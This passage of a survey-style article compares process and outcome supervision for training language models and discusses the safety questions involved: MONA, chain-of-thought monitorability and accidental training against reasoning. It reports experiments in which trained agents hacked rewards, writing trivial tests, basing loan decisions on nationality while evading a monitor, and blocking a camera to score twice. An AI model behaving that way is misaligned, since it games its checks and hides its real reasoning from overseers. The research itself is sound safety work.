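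The policy receives the total as a single reward at the end, so every token in a proof gets the same credit. With partial marks, an attempt that established boundedness still earns more than one that achieved nothing. The model scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style proof problems, and 57% when it could use up to 2 million tokens per problem to summarise and revise its work. It had first been trained to imitate 7,500 proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2, so it may have benefited indirectly from the experts' labels.

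Other 2026 work focuses on the verifier. *ProofVerifier* (2026) proposes a framework for checking proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues obtained step labels from Lean, but their verifier was only slightly better than chance at picking a correct proof, so it is still unclear how much such labels would help training.

Little is known about what the leading commercial laboratories do. Qu and colleagues report that the training methods behind the proprietary systems that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad "remain largely undisclosed". Outsiders therefore can't tell whether those systems learned from step labels, marking schemes or scores for whole proofs. Zheng and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that alignment "remains dominated by outcome reward models", but their survey can describe only what developers publish. DeepSeek, unusually, has explained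 both why it dropped process reward models and how it later trained verifiers to read proofs.

### Long agent tasks

Credit assignment is especially hard in long agent tasks, so the case for finer labels should be strong there. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out the further difficulty that an agent often sees only part of its environment. A program can still check outcomes that leave a visible trace, such as code that passes its tests, but many other tasks have several acceptable outcomes that no rule can list in advance.

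Direct evidence is limited. PRO-Step benefited from step judgements, but its tasks involve a few searches rather than hundreds of actions. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026), a paper from the start-up CoreThink AI, reports a larger gain. Its system checks intermediate steps with rules, so no person or process reward model has to judge them. For example, a tool call must match the tool's declared inputs, and each task in a list must come after the tasks it depends on.

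On programming problems and customer-service-style dialogues, the system beat reinforcement learning by 27.8 points on average at a matched budget. This gain can't be attributed to step checks alone, because the system also learns in a completely different way. It leaves the base model's weights unchanged and searches for a program that combines small specialised models with fixed operations. Replacing the guided search with random choice among the permitted programs cut the median score from 65.6% to 17.5%. The guidance clearly matters, but this result doesn't separate the effect of checking steps from that of comparing the final output with the correct one.

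Such rules also cover only part of what makes a step good. A tool call can have valid inputs and still cancel the wrong order. Bhat restricts the method to tasks with checkable intermediate results and makes no claim about summarising or open-ended writing.

### When each kind of label is worth its cost

Checking only the final answer is better when a program can do it reliably and the developer needs only a correct answer. If the reasoning must also be sound, or no program can judge the result, a person or a model has to read the work. These conditions matter more than the difficulty of the problem, since R1-Zero improved greatly on hard competition problems without step labels.

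A question's difficulty matters relative to what the policy can already do. R1-Zero's training sampled 16 answers per question. If the policy succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of the 16 answers is right for 81% of such questions. If it succeeds 1% of the time, that falls to 15%, and the other 85% of questions provide no signal about correctness unless step labels or partial marks rank the failed attempts. Developers also have cheaper options, such as starting with a stronger model or, as Qu and colleagues did, leaving out problems that the starting model never solves.

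A longer answer makes it harder to work out which step deserves the credit, but it also gives noisy labels more chances to be wrong. Suppose a labeller wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, independently of one another. A flawless 20-step solution then has every step accepted 36% of the time, and a flawless 100-step solution 0.6% of the time. For the longer solution to have every step accepted 90% of the time, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Long tasks therefore need finer labels most, but they also need more accurate labels than models or people usually provide.

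Comparisons of the two kinds of supervision often leave out the cost of the labels. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) examines how much step labels help for a fixed number of examples. It uses a compliance assistant that reasons through 12 legal steps. Labelling every step takes 12 judgements per example instead of one, so the same budget might buy many more final verdicts. Automatic labels can be expensive too. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) estimates that producing one training example by tree search with rollouts can take up to 20 million tokens and cost up to hundreds of dollars.

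Step labels add the least cost where no program can check the result, because an expert has to read the work closely anyway. For a math problem with a known answer, they require paying a person to read a solution that a program could have graded for almost nothing.

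## What rewarding the reasoning means for safety

A program that checks only the final answer gives full credit for a correct one, however the model reached it. Some researchers therefore want people to judge the reasoning even where a program could grade the answer, because they expect this to make the model safer. Others worry that grading the reasoning will spoil one of the few ways to find out what the model is doing.

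### The case for supervising process

In *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought place machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At the process-based end, developers break a task into parts that people understand, then supervise each part directly. At the outcome-based end, training adjusts the whole system until its final results score well. For example, an outcome-based business adviser learns from returns and favours whatever looks good in hindsight, while a process-based one learns to choose actions that a well-equipped human supervisor judges in advance to be good.

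One reason to reward the process rather than the outcome is that outcomes are often unavailable. Nobody can wait 30 years to see whether a forecast was right before training on it, but a reader can check how the forecaster reached it. The other reason is that systems may learn to game outcome measures, which can't fully separate things that are good from things that only seem good. A capable enough system will eventually compromise a sensor if that raises its score more easily than doing the job. Stuhlmüller and Byun think developers can avoid this if they understand the role of every part of the system and have good reason to think that the part fulfils it, an approach they call "safety by construction".

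Ought also expects strong pressure to train on outcomes instead, because training all the parts of a system together can almost always improve any one metric. The parts then lose their separate meanings. A commenter on Ought's essay suggested using scarce human supervision to specify outcomes better. That seems right for school arithmetic, but it is little help with a 30-year forecast, whose outcome won't be known for decades.

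Lightman and colleagues applied the argument to step labels, calling process supervision "inherently safer" because it rewards reasoning that people endorse instead of using outcomes as a proxy. Safer methods often reduce performance, a loss known as an alignment tax. Since their process reward model chose correct answers more often than the outcome reward model did, they concluded that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", which would encourage developers to adopt it.

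They didn't train a policy on either kind of reward, though. They used step labels to choose better among finished answers, and they warn that this benefit may not extend beyond mathematics. Cheng and colleagues did train a policy on a process reward model alone, and the policy exploited that model. It is therefore still unknown whether the tax is negative in training.

### A step can be right without mattering

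The safety argument for step labels tends to conflate the claim that each written step looks right to a person with the claim that the written steps produced the answer, a property known as faithfulness. Suppose a model has seen the ticket problem before and recalls that the answer is 23. It then writes "36 − 9 = 27" and "50 − 27 = 23" because solutions usually show working. An annotator would rightly mark both steps correct, although the model would have answered 23 without them. Uesato and colleagues found a lower rate of flawed reasoning with process supervision, which is evidence only for the first claim.

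Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used 50 rollouts from each point in a model's reasoning to estimate how much each step changed the model's chance of reaching its original answer. In one geometry solution, the model twice stopped to look for a mistake, using similar words each time. The first check didn't change this chance, but the second uncovered a sign error in the position of a point and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

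Model judges were better than a simple baseline at identifying the steps that mattered, but they scored well below the best achievable score. A judge trained for the task came fairly close to that score on solutions with wrong answers, but not on those with right answers. The text of a step therefore seems to contain only part of the information about its effect.

Rollouts measure this effect directly, so they come closer to testing faithfulness than human step labels do. But a step can be necessary and still score zero. If the model always begins the ticket problem with "3 × 12 = 36", writing that line doesn't change its chance of success, even if it couldn't solve the problem without it.

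Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that researchers should state which of the two properties they have tested. In one of their case studies, three model judges used a reference answer to grade analyses of whether code was secure. For one model's analyses, the judges' majority grade matched the human grade 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. In the other study, a monitor correctly identified which answers a hint in the prompt had changed. A rule that looked only at the final answers did equally well, so the monitor's success doesn't show that the written reasoning was faithful or even useful.

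### How MONA works

Even accurate step rewards don't remove the incentive to game a later outcome. Because ordinary reinforcement learning also credits a step with later rewards, a policy can learn to take an innocent-looking step that makes a later reward easier to get in a way nobody intended. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. Their method, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", works as follows:

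1. The agent takes an action.
2. An overseer, either a person or a model, forecasts how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next.
3. The action earns its immediate reward plus the overseer's forecast.
4. Training adjusts that action using only this sum. Later rewards have no effect on it.

In symbols, with r for the immediate reward:

MONA credit for action i = r(i) + approval(i)

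An agent trained with MONA can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose early steps look useful to the overseer. MONA differs from process feedback alone because it does not pass later rewards back to earlier steps. A member of the team explained in a discussion of *MONA* that developers can give feedback on every step and still pass rewards back. In the main experiments, both methods received identical feedback and differed only in whether later rewards were passed back.

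In one of these experiments, a language model first writes tests for a programming task and then writes code to pass them. An evaluator scores whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the task. Suppose the possible rewards are:

| Tests written | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Ordinary credit for writing the tests | MONA credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
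| Correct but trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because the code passes them easily. MONA does not create this incentive, and it could favour thorough tests if the overseer predicts that they will be more useful.

### What MONA prevented and what it cost

Ordinary reinforcement learning led to reward hacking in all three environments where the team tested MONA. In the programming task, it produced the trivial tests described above. The resulting policy earned more measured reward than MONA's, but its code did worse on thorough held-out tests.

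In the second environment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The team built the data so that using nationality raised the score. Under ordinary training, the decisions came to depend on nationality, even though a monitor penalised any mention of it and found almost none. The team confirmed this dependence by changing only the nationality in each application. With MONA, the decisions didn't depend on nationality, and the score was roughly the best possible without that information.

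The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from data the original team released. With ordinary training, the agent exploited the camera 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

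Those MONA figures depend on a perfect forecast, which the team computed from a policy that already behaved as intended. Heath replaced it with forecasts from trained classifiers. The best run showed no reward hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, versus about a million in the original work, so the agent may not have learned enough, and we can't tell from this experiment whether hacking would return with longer training.

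The forecast also has to be independent of what the agent's action leads to. In the loan task, the team based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application. The decisions came to depend on nationality again. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out step feedback generated from outcomes, and cite the paper behind Math-Shepherd as an example. These labels are the cheapest kind and can improve credit assignment, but they lose most of the safety benefit MONA is meant to provide.

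It's hard to judge from these tests how much MONA reduces useful performance, because the reward it gave up came from behaviour the designers didn't want. It should reduce performance where the reward is accurate and the best strategy is one that no overseer would foresee. MONA also can't prevent reward hacking within a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear, and the agent still has an incentive to impress the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues developed it for future systems whose strategies people may not understand well enough to evaluate, and they don't recommend it for current systems.

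### The case against grading chains of thought

When Lightman and colleagues collected their labels, a model's solution and its chain of thought were the same text. Newer reasoning models usually write a long chain of thought and then a separate answer. Developers can reward the chain of thought, and they can also have an automated monitor read it for signs of intended misbehaviour.

In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations warn that rewarding a model's reasoning may conflict with monitoring it for misbehaviour. If training rewards only the final answer, it mainly pushes the reasoning to help reach that answer. If training also rewards the reasoning for looking a certain way, the text may reflect the model's actual decisions less faithfully. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz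 takes a stricter position in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, where he argues that developers should never train on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour.

Laboratories have partly adopted this view. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the chain of thought as a private space where a model can think without punishment. In almost every setting OpenAI tested, monitoring this text was much more effective than monitoring only actions and final outputs. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) see a "tentative industry consensus" that chains of thought are worth preserving. They acknowledge that the text is often unfaithful on easy tasks, but expect it to be informative on tasks a model can't do without written reasoning.

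A policy of not grading reasoning is also easy to break by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected two earlier models. Redwood estimates that checking 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught it. Anthropic wasn't relying heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring in its risk assessment, so the main immediate harm was lower confidence in what these models' reasoning reveals.

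In MONA's loan experiment, the reward for the later decision seems to have mattered more than the grading of the text. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty and so rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still didn't mention it and the results were much the same. The experiment is therefore not direct evidence that grading text makes it less informative.

Leaving the chain of thought ungraded may not be enough to preserve it either. OpenAI found little loss of monitorability over two large reinforcement learning runs in 2025. But in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Pachocki and colleagues concluded from two indirect measures that models will become harder to monitor this way as they grow more capable. Constantin reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) that safety researchers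 already think OpenAI's Astra model does less of its reasoning in visible text.

### Ways to reward good reasoning without grading private thought

One answer to the conflict is to grade only what the model presents to the user. This suits proofs especially well, because a finished proof is itself reasoning. The verifiers behind DeepSeekMath-V2 judge the proof, so a developer can reward rigour without scoring the thinking that came before it. But Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so grading the answer can also affect the reasoning.

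Developers can also supervise actions. MONA's overseer can approve a set of tests or a move on a grid without reading the agent's private reasoning. This works best when the action makes its purpose clear. If the overseer needs an explanation, the agent could provide one for review, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that this makes reward hacking within a single step more likely.

Some rewards on reasoning may be harmless. The framework in the post *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* classifies such rewards as aligned with the outcome reward, unrelated to it or in conflict with it. In a task that required tracking coin flips, a conflicting length penalty led the model to use abbreviations that readers could no longer interpret reliably. A label that rewards correct arithmetic should usually agree with a check of the final answer. If the framework is right, such a label should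 do less damage than a penalty on reasoning the model needs to reach a high reward.

Developers might train reasoning to be more informative, as the title of *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) suggests. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* that training on checkable answers can itself make reasoning more informative, but the effect depends strongly on the training data. Better performance didn't reliably bring more transparency.

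Korbak and colleagues say a developer might reasonably accept process supervision that greatly improved a model's alignment but made monitoring its chain of thought slightly less effective. They also warn that firm commitments to preserve chains of thought could rule out useful safety methods. Judging this trade-off requires measuring both effects, but the step-label experiments on mathematics measured mainly accuracy.

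### Steps that people can't follow

Every form of human process supervision depends on what the overseer can understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that experts thought was a blunder until after the game, when they recognised it as brilliant. An expert labelling moves as they were played would probably have marked it as a mistake, and Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would have struggled to learn the move.

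In Go, limiting an agent to steps that people can follow would have weakened it for no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is less reliable, a strategy that nobody understands might be brilliant or might exploit a fault in the reward. The limit therefore makes most sense where developers trust the overseer's judgement more than the outcome measure.

Overseers can extend that judgement by dividing a task into smaller parts, as Stuhlmüller and Byun propose, or by asking a research team or a prediction market to forecast an action's value, as Farquhar and colleagues suggest. But a stronger forecaster may correctly predict a high reward without noticing that the agent would earn it in an unintended way.

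AI assistance can help too, but Shah and Farquhar report that showing fact-checkers the AI's reasoning and confidence as well as its evidence could make them trust it too much and lower their accuracy. This is a particular concern for step labels, because annotators have to read a model's reasoning and decide whether to accept it.
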